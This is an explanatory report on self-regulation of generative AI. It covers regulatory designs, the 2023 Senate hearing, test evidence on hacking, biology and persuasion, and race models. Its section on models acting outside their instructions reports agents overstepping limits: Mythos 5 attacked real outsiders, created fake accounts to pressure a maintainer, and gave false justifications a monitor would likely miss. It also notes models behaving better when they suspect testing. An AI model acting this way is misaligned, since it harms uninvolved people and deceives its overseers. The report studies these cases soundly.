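# Can Generative AI Companies Regulate Themselves, and Should They Help Write the Rules?

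## What self-regulation means and what is disputed

Self-regulation of generative AI means that the companies building it set their own safety rules, check whether they follow them and decide what happens when they break one. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether that is enough, and about how much say the companies should have in rules that someone else enforces.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or actions in response to instructions. It includes chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer. Both are built on models. Brookings' *The US government should regulate AI if it wants to lead* (2023) described ChatGPT as a large-scale probability machine that predicts the next word from its training data. Programmers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, as they do with ordinary software,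 so its makers learn much of what it can do by testing it.

A developer is a company, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains such models. A firm that only builds products on another company's model is not a developer in this sense. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Experts from universities, think tanks and industry introduced the term in a July 2023 white paper. Some of them later explained in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that they meant highly capable models that could also have dangerous capabilities. The frontier moves as models improve, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, is now far behind it.

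### Four ways to regulate an industry

Any rule for companies needs someone to write it, someone to check compliance and someone who can punish violations. Four common arrangements divide these jobs differently.

| Arrangement | Everyday example | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Age ratings for films in the United States | The film industry's trade association | The association's ratings board | The association, by withdrawing a rating |
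| Co-regulation | Toy safety in the European Union | Legislators set the duty; standards bodies with manufacturers on their committees write the detail | The manufacturer, then national inspectors | National authorities, which can order a toy off sale |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Stockbrokers in the United States | An industry-funded body, subject to a federal agency's approval | The same body's examiners, under the agency's eye | The body, with appeal to the agency and the courts |
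| Direct regulation | Prescription medicines in the United States | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA | The FDA and the courts |

The last column matters most. A film studio can ignore the ratings system without breaking any law, but a toy maker, stockbroker or drug company that ignores its industry's rules can lose the right to sell.

Under co-regulation, legislators set a duty and industry helps write or apply the detailed rules under public supervision. For example, the law may require that a toy not choke a small child, while industry helps decide how small a loose part may be. The European Union's AI Act is already close to this. It puts legal duties on companies but, as Thomas (2026) pointed out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, it leaves the technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants.

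A self-regulatory organisation differs from plain self-regulation because a government agency supervises it. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A wholesale rewrite goes out for public comment before approval and often takes a few months. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them permanently.

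Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants Congress to copy this design for AI, says that statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight distinguish it from a voluntary club. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has none of these three features. In April 2026, its members included every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI.

Under direct regulation, a public authority writes and enforces the rules, but companies still do much of the work. For example, a drug maker runs its own clinical trials, and FDA staff judge the results.

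### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, a US Senate subcommittee asked three witnesses what the rules for AI should be. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, already contains most of the later dispute.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested licences and tests for models above a capability threshold. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from a federal commission. He proposed an agency that could grant and revoke AI licences, and Altman agreed.

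When Senator Graham asked whether a new agency should regulate the technology, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, answered, "I don't think so." She wanted existing regulators to apply rules for particular high-risk uses, though she agreed when another senator objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. She also described a form of self-regulation by a single company, IBM's internal AI ethics board, which sets guardrails for the whole firm.

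Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies, asked for a safety review of AI products before wide release, like the FDA's review of drugs. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the authority to recall them, and he asked for public funding for research into more honest AI.

Axios' *AI leaders*, a news report on the hearing, said it was odd for the leaders of a new technology to be practically begging for regulation. It also reported two complaints that have persisted. Some people in the industry feared that rules would lock in the leading companies' advantage, and critics outside the industry said Congress was not consulting widely enough.

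### Four claims inside one argument

The case against self-regulation combines four claims: the harms from generative AI are serious, people outside the companies bear much of the harm, companies will not contain the danger on their own, and public authorities can do better. Critics tend to present these as a single argument, but evidence can support one claim while weakening another.

Tests and incident records bear directly on how serious the harms are, because that depends on the models and what people do with them. The kind of harm matters as much as its size. Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. A court can do something about that. Thomas worries about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own, where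 the damage may be irreversible before any court has looked at it. A person could reasonably prefer lawsuits to licences if they expect only false accusations and bad advice, but anyone who expects mass casualties needs a check before release.

Self-regulation could still have a role where serious harm is possible if the company responsible paid for the harm. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* predicted that, without enforceable common standards, some firms would cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the costs. Companies do pay for some of their mistakes, through lawsuits and lost customers. Montgomery made a similar point when she said that society grants IBM its licence to operate. But this deterrent weakens as the harm grows. Thomas notes that after a catastrophe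 a developer would owe far more than it could pay, and a company that knows this will give the risk too little weight beforehand.

The claim that companies will not contain the danger unaided can mean that they do not want to or that competition prevents them, and people often conflate the two. Marcus emphasized motive. "The sums of money at stake are mindboggling. Missions drift," he told the senators. Many people inside the industry emphasize competition. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the mood as a belief that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. The remedy depends on which reading is right, because a company that cares about the danger but fears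 its rivals ought to welcome a rule that binds them too, while one that does not care will fight or evade it.

The case for law depends on the claim that public authorities can do better, but that claim gets the least argument. Bad behaviour by companies does not show that an agency would behave well. Senator Richard Durbin conceded at the hearing that the Senate is designed to slow things down. Thomas adds that a regulator would lack information that only insiders hold, that government pay and hiring rules would make it hard to recruit people who could interpret it, and that a framework fitted to one generation of models would need substantial revision for the next. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission and a critic of self-regulation, shares part of this concern, warning in Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, that lawmakers tend to define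 the future by what they know today.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the US government has spent decades stretching laws written for other purposes and industries to cover new technology, and that Congress should now create a new expert agency. If they are right, the poor record of existing regulators tells us little about what a properly equipped one could do, though it is some evidence that Congress seldom equips regulators properly.

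### Enforcing a rule and helping to write it

At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name the reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. "This is your chance, folks, to tell us how to get this right," he said. Two of the three witnesses worked for companies that the rules would bind, OpenAI and IBM. Kennedy was asking them to propose rules, not to enforce them.

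In a single statement, Marcus distinguished between letting AI companies judge themselves, which he opposed, and involving them in regulation, which he supported. He said that the big companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us" and asked why anyone should. He then said, "we need the tech companies involved, both big and small," along with independent scientists who could examine systems before release and help governments hold the companies to account.

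The argument for letting AI companies help write the rules rests mostly on what they know. Details of training data, training methods and safety tests are either trade secrets or unwritten knowledge held by staff. The argument for keeping the companies out is that they have a large stake in what the rules say. Neither argument determines who should have the power to impose fines.

Proposals also differ in the role they give companies. Thomas would give every large developer a seat on the rule-making board, alongside independent directors, and give a federal agency the final say over rules and penalties. Legislators could instead write the rules and leave the checking to companies. Montgomery proposed roughly this when she suggested that the law require companies to assess the impact of their higher-risk systems and attest that they had done so. Saying that "the industry should not regulate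 itself" therefore doesn't make clear which of these designs a person would accept.

### Who holds which position

Marcus and Wheeler are the clearest advocates of public rules. Marcus's *Two Models of AI Oversight*, published a few weeks after the hearing, called for government approval of any AI deployed at large scale and for independent audits afterwards. He argued that nobody would leave the pharmaceutical industry entirely to regulate itself. He feared that companies would write the rules "without outside input", but he did not ask for them to be excluded. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), published that September, addressed the need to make developers' decisions serve the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also want federal law, with civil society represented and more say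 for creators, users and the people AI affects.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, went further than Marcus on whether companies should help write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, his response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei probably means well. But he thought it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulatory system, because the proposals on offer all happened to benefit Anthropic. One proposal was to place outside evaluators inside each company, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it.

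The Trump administration has taken the opposite side. In September 2026, just after company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House, the president said of the companies that "they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Within weeks, the administration was telling companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional", which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, found striking so soon after the president had endorsed a voluntary system. Outside government, City Journal, a conservative-leaning policy magazine, has called self-regulation "the best prospect for sensible measures". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the accord could work, but only with binding enforcement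 or federal oversight.

Several developers now ask for legislation. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was no path forward without regulation. But developers want different laws. In June, Google's president of global affairs proposed a federally overseen, industry-backed standards body, which is close to a self-regulatory organisation (Walker, 2026), while Anthropic wanted government testing modelled on aviation (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the bending of rules towards the interests of the regulated industry. He argued that small firms, unlike big laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed costs.

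### From May 2023 to December 2026

After the hearing, the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with the major AI companies. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, saw them as one reason for optimism, with the Federal Trade Commission as their enforcer. President Biden issued an executive order that year directing federal agencies to develop AI standards, and the European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025 and adopted what the Hoover Institution (2026) calls a "light touch" posture. That December he issued an order seeking to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 he sent Congress a legislative framework. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers still took effect in 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and outside oversight, and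 Altman agreed within hours. The White House accord followed on 29 September. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called again for limits. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement since September.

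## How dangerous generative AI has proved in tests and in use

Generative AI can harm the people who use it, help people who want to harm others, or do damage on its own while carrying out a task. The evidence on these harms is uneven. Much of what the public knows about harm to users comes from lawsuits. Evidence of misuse comes mostly from tests and experiments, because researchers can measure what a model can do long before anyone catches a criminal using it that way. There are now real incidents of models overstepping their instructions, though the best-documented ones happened during testing.

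### Harm to users

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed its own suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

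These are unproven allegations, and even a true complaint is a poor guide to how common a harm is, because lawyers choose the worst cases. A chat log can prove what the software wrote to someone who later died, but not that the person would otherwise have lived. Estimating a rate would require a large sample of conversations, which OpenAI holds.

A court may not need the rate to decide the states' central allegation, which concerns what OpenAI told the public about its product. A judge can compare those statements with what the company knew when it made them.

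### Breaking into computer networks

The evidence on misuse is strongest for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed the hardest one.

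AISI spent five months on that range, Zero Energy, working with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, so they had to find a way in that its builders had not intended.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
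|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, with no human help. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this result does not mean that anyone with the public version can break into a real company. For the test, AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public version, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

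The missing security team may matter most, because Zero Energy did not penalise a model for being noticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluator's report on the earlier of the two models, found perfect average scores on individual tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for evasion, or avoiding detection, rose only from 51% to 52%.

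The two evaluators also seem to disagree about how far the ability extends. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI thought its results supported that rating for both models. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened ones. Much of the difference may come from what each evaluator counts as "hardened". A network can follow good practice, as Zero Energy did, and still be easier to enter than a system that specialists have spent years defending.

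The price deserves as much attention as the success rate because most organisations are not specialists. A criminal group that could never have hired a skilled intruder for two days can afford $168. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects this kind of change, in which AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without altering what they want.

Tests have so far shown more danger than has appeared in use. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but Martin (2026) reported that September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. His report is real evidence against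 the most alarming forecasts, but weak evidence about conditions in December, because GPT-6.2 Astra did not come out until November and a victim often cannot tell whether an intruder used AI.

### Biological weapons

Nobody can run the equivalent of Zero Energy for a biological weapon, so researchers measure knowledge or watch people attempt harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

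Models surpassed many experts in knowledge some time ago. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) poses 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored about 44%.

A model's ability to answer questions doesn't show that it can help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet, others with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the group with AI finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success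 on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

That trial is the more direct evidence of the two, and it is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it reveals little about those of December 2026. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Its participants were also novices, and a trained biologist with bad intentions might gain more or less than they did.

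The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was similarly inconclusive. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The report's experts found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. The case for alarm about biology therefore rests on a danger that developers have not ruled out, whereas testers have seen models succeed at hacking. How much weight that danger deserves depends on the possible harm, which could be enormous.

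### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand and stood to earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm. Another 2026 experiment seems to contradict these findings.

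Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing the popular fear that a chatbot could quietly change its users' opinions. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

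The results are compatible. The AI's advantage over the experts came from delivering a lot of information quickly, and coached humans could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that slips in an occasional remark while someone plans a holiday has little chance to deliver that much. Together, the experiments suggest that hidden influence through everyday assistants is a smaller danger than open persuasion at scale by political campaigns or fraudsters who can get people into a conversation. Neither experiment measured votes, and the eight-week one covered a single policy, while people may hold other beliefs more loosely.

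### Models that act outside their instructions

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems and found that an AI agent was targeting people who had nothing to do with its test. The institute had been testing whether seven models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent could reach outsiders because the institute had disabled the developers' filters against hacking, as it usually does to measure a model's full ability, and had left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools.

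In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among AISI's 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

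The institute accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

One explanation was that the model had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the episode in a simulation from just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model carry on with its task and, separately, asked it direct questions about the situation.

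After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample with all 16 edits in place, so simple ignorance no longer explains the behaviour. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They noted that such an order would normally come from the user or the system's operator, and that a model might give more weight to an order from them.

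The replays are also relevant to whether a company can catch such conduct by itself. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor arguments that the maintainer was not real, and every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported that conclusion. Developers use automated monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that Anthropic had already studied a separate incident of its own involving Mythos 5 and found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour, because similar false reasoning made it look acceptable.

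Mythos 5 was not the only model to behave this way. In 100 further simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other models, including three newer Claude models, did so in 1% of runs or fewer. The lower rates among newer Claude models could mean that Anthropic had fixed much of the problem, but those models were also far more likely to suspect that they were being tested, which may have made them behave better. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, and a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real.

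It is harder to establish how often this happens outside such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. The models had been told there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

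Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is reassuring, but with large qualifications. The transcripts came from sources such as evaluations and training, and many gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone, so the figure is not a rate for agents at work in ordinary businesses. Anthropic also did the search itself and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first pass. Its earlier search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident.

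### The argument that the danger is overstated

Some writers accept these results but draw a calmer conclusion. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) discuss similar episodes, including one in which OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They argue that such models are not pursuing aims of their own. In their view, the models extend a plan already under way and cannot reconsider whether it still makes sense, so the incidents reveal the limits of AI's intelligence.

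This fits one feature of the replays, in which Mythos 5 judged the attack correctly when asked about it but otherwise carried on. It fits less well with Claude Opus 5, whose reasoning in one run rejected such an attack as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". In any case, sabotage would do the maintainer of a project just as much harm if the model had acted thoughtlessly. Archer and Suhendra agree that the risk is real but disagree about its cause.

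Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a broader challenge in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species.

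The same reasoning can apply to harm. A criminal who can break into a network still has to choose a victim, extract money and avoid arrest, which may help explain why attacks had not reached record levels by September, even though patching had.

The weak point is that these delays may slow defenders more than attackers. A hospital needs budgets, approvals and staff before it can use AI to defend itself, while an attacker does not. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, slow institutions will delay the benefits of AI in security more than the harms.

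Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences rather than a wait-and-see approach. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, which makes it unwise to rely only on models behaving well or on keeping them from people who would misuse them. The July incident, where a maintainer stopped Mythos 5 by reading the code carefully, supports their view. So does the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 warning that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations open to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses.

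Resilience works better against some harms than others, because an organisation can patch a known software flaw in days, but a population cannot become immune to a new disease that fast. The case for resilience also gives little support to self-regulation, since hospitals and software maintainers would bear costs that developers had helped to create.

### What a developer could control alone

OpenAI could change how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager without anyone else's agreement. It trains the model, designs the product, decides who may open an account and writes the advertising. A cautious company might lose some customers to a less cautious one, but its own users would be safer whatever its rivals did. Harm to users is therefore the area where self-regulation could work, if a company chose to pursue it.

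A developer has less control over agents that overstep their limits, because safety also depends on whoever runs the model. The developer can train agents to respect limits, and the newer Claude models suggest that such training may help. But AISI chose to leave internet access open in its July test and did not monitor the test live. A business makes the same kind of choice when it decides which accounts and networks an agent can reach.

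Misuse is the hardest case, though a developer can do a good deal to limit it on its own service. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also watches high-risk accounts more closely. Persistent attackers will still look for requests that get through.

None of this affects other companies' models, which is the larger difficulty. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker can then neither monitor nor withdraw that copy. In the summer of 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported AISI's finding that the best open-weight models matched the hacking performance that leading closed models had shown four months earlier. AISI said the lag had been six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that closed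 models had made since February.

If they do, and the lag stays between four and ten months, people will be able to download a model with something like GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability and no working safeguards during 2027. The same holds for biological knowledge and persuasion, because a company can stop its own chatbot from helping but cannot stop someone from using another one. OpenAI's restraint would still give defenders more time. How useful that time is depends on what other developers, including some in other countries, release and on how many organisations have repaired their networks by then.

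## What theory predicts about self-regulation and industry help with rules

A developer can make its own chatbot safer whatever its rivals do, but this takes time and money. Economists and other theorists have built models to work out when a profit-seeking company would do so anyway. The models are simple, usually with two or three players and invented numbers, so they can't forecast what OpenAI or Anthropic will do. They are useful because their assumptions are explicit, and people who disagree about self-regulation are often assuming different things.

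### Why a company may take too little care

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on another month of testing before releasing a model. The testing would save the company an expected $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers. It would also prevent an expected $200 million in losses to people and organizations that never bought anything from the company, such as hospitals whose networks criminals would otherwise break into with the model's help. A company that counts only its own money will ignore these losses, called externalities, and skip the testing, even though the testing would leave society $180 million better off.

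The usual remedy is to make the company liable for the harm it causes. If courts made it compensate the hospitals, testing would cost it less than the damages. This works for ordinary accidents but fails for the catastrophes that Thomas worries about, because limited liability protects shareholders from damages the company cannot pay. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion because it cannot lose more than it is worth. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the danger.

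Customers could instead reward careful companies by paying more for their models, but only if they could tell which companies are careful. From outside, a developer that tested a model for six weeks looks much like one that tested it for six days and wrote a longer report. If nobody can verify a promise, a company that breaks it gets the same credit as one that keeps it, and avoids the expense.

### A game between two developers

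Competition adds another problem. In a hypothetical market, two developers each choose whether to go carefully or fast. If both are careful, each earns 5. If one goes fast while the other is careful, the fast one earns 7 and the careful one earns 2. If both go fast, each earns 4. Each developer that goes fast also causes outsiders a loss of 5.

| Choices | What the developers earn | What outsiders lose | Total for society |
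|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 and 5 | 0 | 10 |
| One fast, one careful | 7 and 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Both fast | 4 and 4 | 10 | −2 |

If its rival is careful, a developer earns 7 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it earns 4 by going fast and 2 by being careful. Going fast earns 2 more in either case, so both go fast and earn 4 each, although each would earn 5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers together lose only 2 by both going fast, while outsiders lose 10.

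A joint promise to be careful changes none of these numbers, so each developer still gains 2 by breaking it. If an inspector catches a fast developer with probability p and fines it F, however, going fast costs an expected p × F, and both developers choose care once p × F exceeds 2. An inspector who catches half of the offenders needs a fine above 4. One who catches a tenth of them needs a fine above 20, almost three times what even a successful racer earns. A fine that large will not deter a developer that cannot pay it, but better inspection can, because it lowers the fine needed.

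Even imperfect lawsuits could do the same job. A fast developer that had to pay for more than 40% of the harm it caused would do better by being careful.

The game also shows why a company might sincerely ask for a law that binds it. Each developer earns 5 under an enforced rule and 4 without one, but only if the rule covers both. If a foreign rival goes fast regardless, a domestic developer earns 2 under the rule and 4 without it, so it will oppose the rule even though the rule halves the harm to outsiders.

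### Models of a race

The best-known model of this kind is older than generative AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. The paper came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, so when e = 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

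When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety s slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n with n teams. The two effects cancel when safety equals μ divided by e × n, up to the maximum safety of 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

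Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

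Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities, because the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, since a higher level would give its rival a reason to try to overtake it. Two teams that know they are almost equally capable take almost no precautions.

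That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that the slightest edge wins the whole race, that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that no team can respond to what the others do. It also concerns rivals learning of each other's progress. The model doesn't include a government, so the result is not a reason to withhold test results from a government.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a more recent model of the race to build AI as capable as people, reaches an even gloomier conclusion. It finds that when a potential catastrophe would fall on all players alike, they race however large it is, whereas many people expect that a big enough one would eventually frighten them into stopping. A company that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the same catastrophe whether it races or waits, so only the prize affects its decision.

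Companies can escape this trap if one company's restraint causes another's. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. The game above shows when companies might manage without enforcement. Suppose the two developers play it every year, and each stays careful until the other cheats, then goes fast forever. Cheating gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Both will stay careful if next year's earnings are worth at least two-thirds as much to them as this year's. If cheating takes two years to detect, this minimum rises to about 82%.

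*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a much richer version, in which two firms can adjust their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

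The outcome depends on the rate of disasters, averaged to reflect how the danger grows during a race. If that rate is below (1 − g) × (α − β), firms that start level with safety research will not keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is still a stable outcome but racing no matter what is not. Between these thresholds, the firms could settle into either pacing or racing. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

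Trust between companies matters most in the middle range. In one of the paper's examples, where the rate is 0.9, two firms that start level earn about 16% more if both pace forever than if both race forever. But a leader that slows down until a determined racer catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and a firm that maximises profit won't accept even that small loss.

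In this model, firms slow down only when their own profits are in danger. An accident that killed many people but left the industry's earnings intact would not slow them at all. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. A law closing any developer responsible for a serious accident could therefore encourage caution even before anyone applied it, because such an accident would then threaten the developer's profits.

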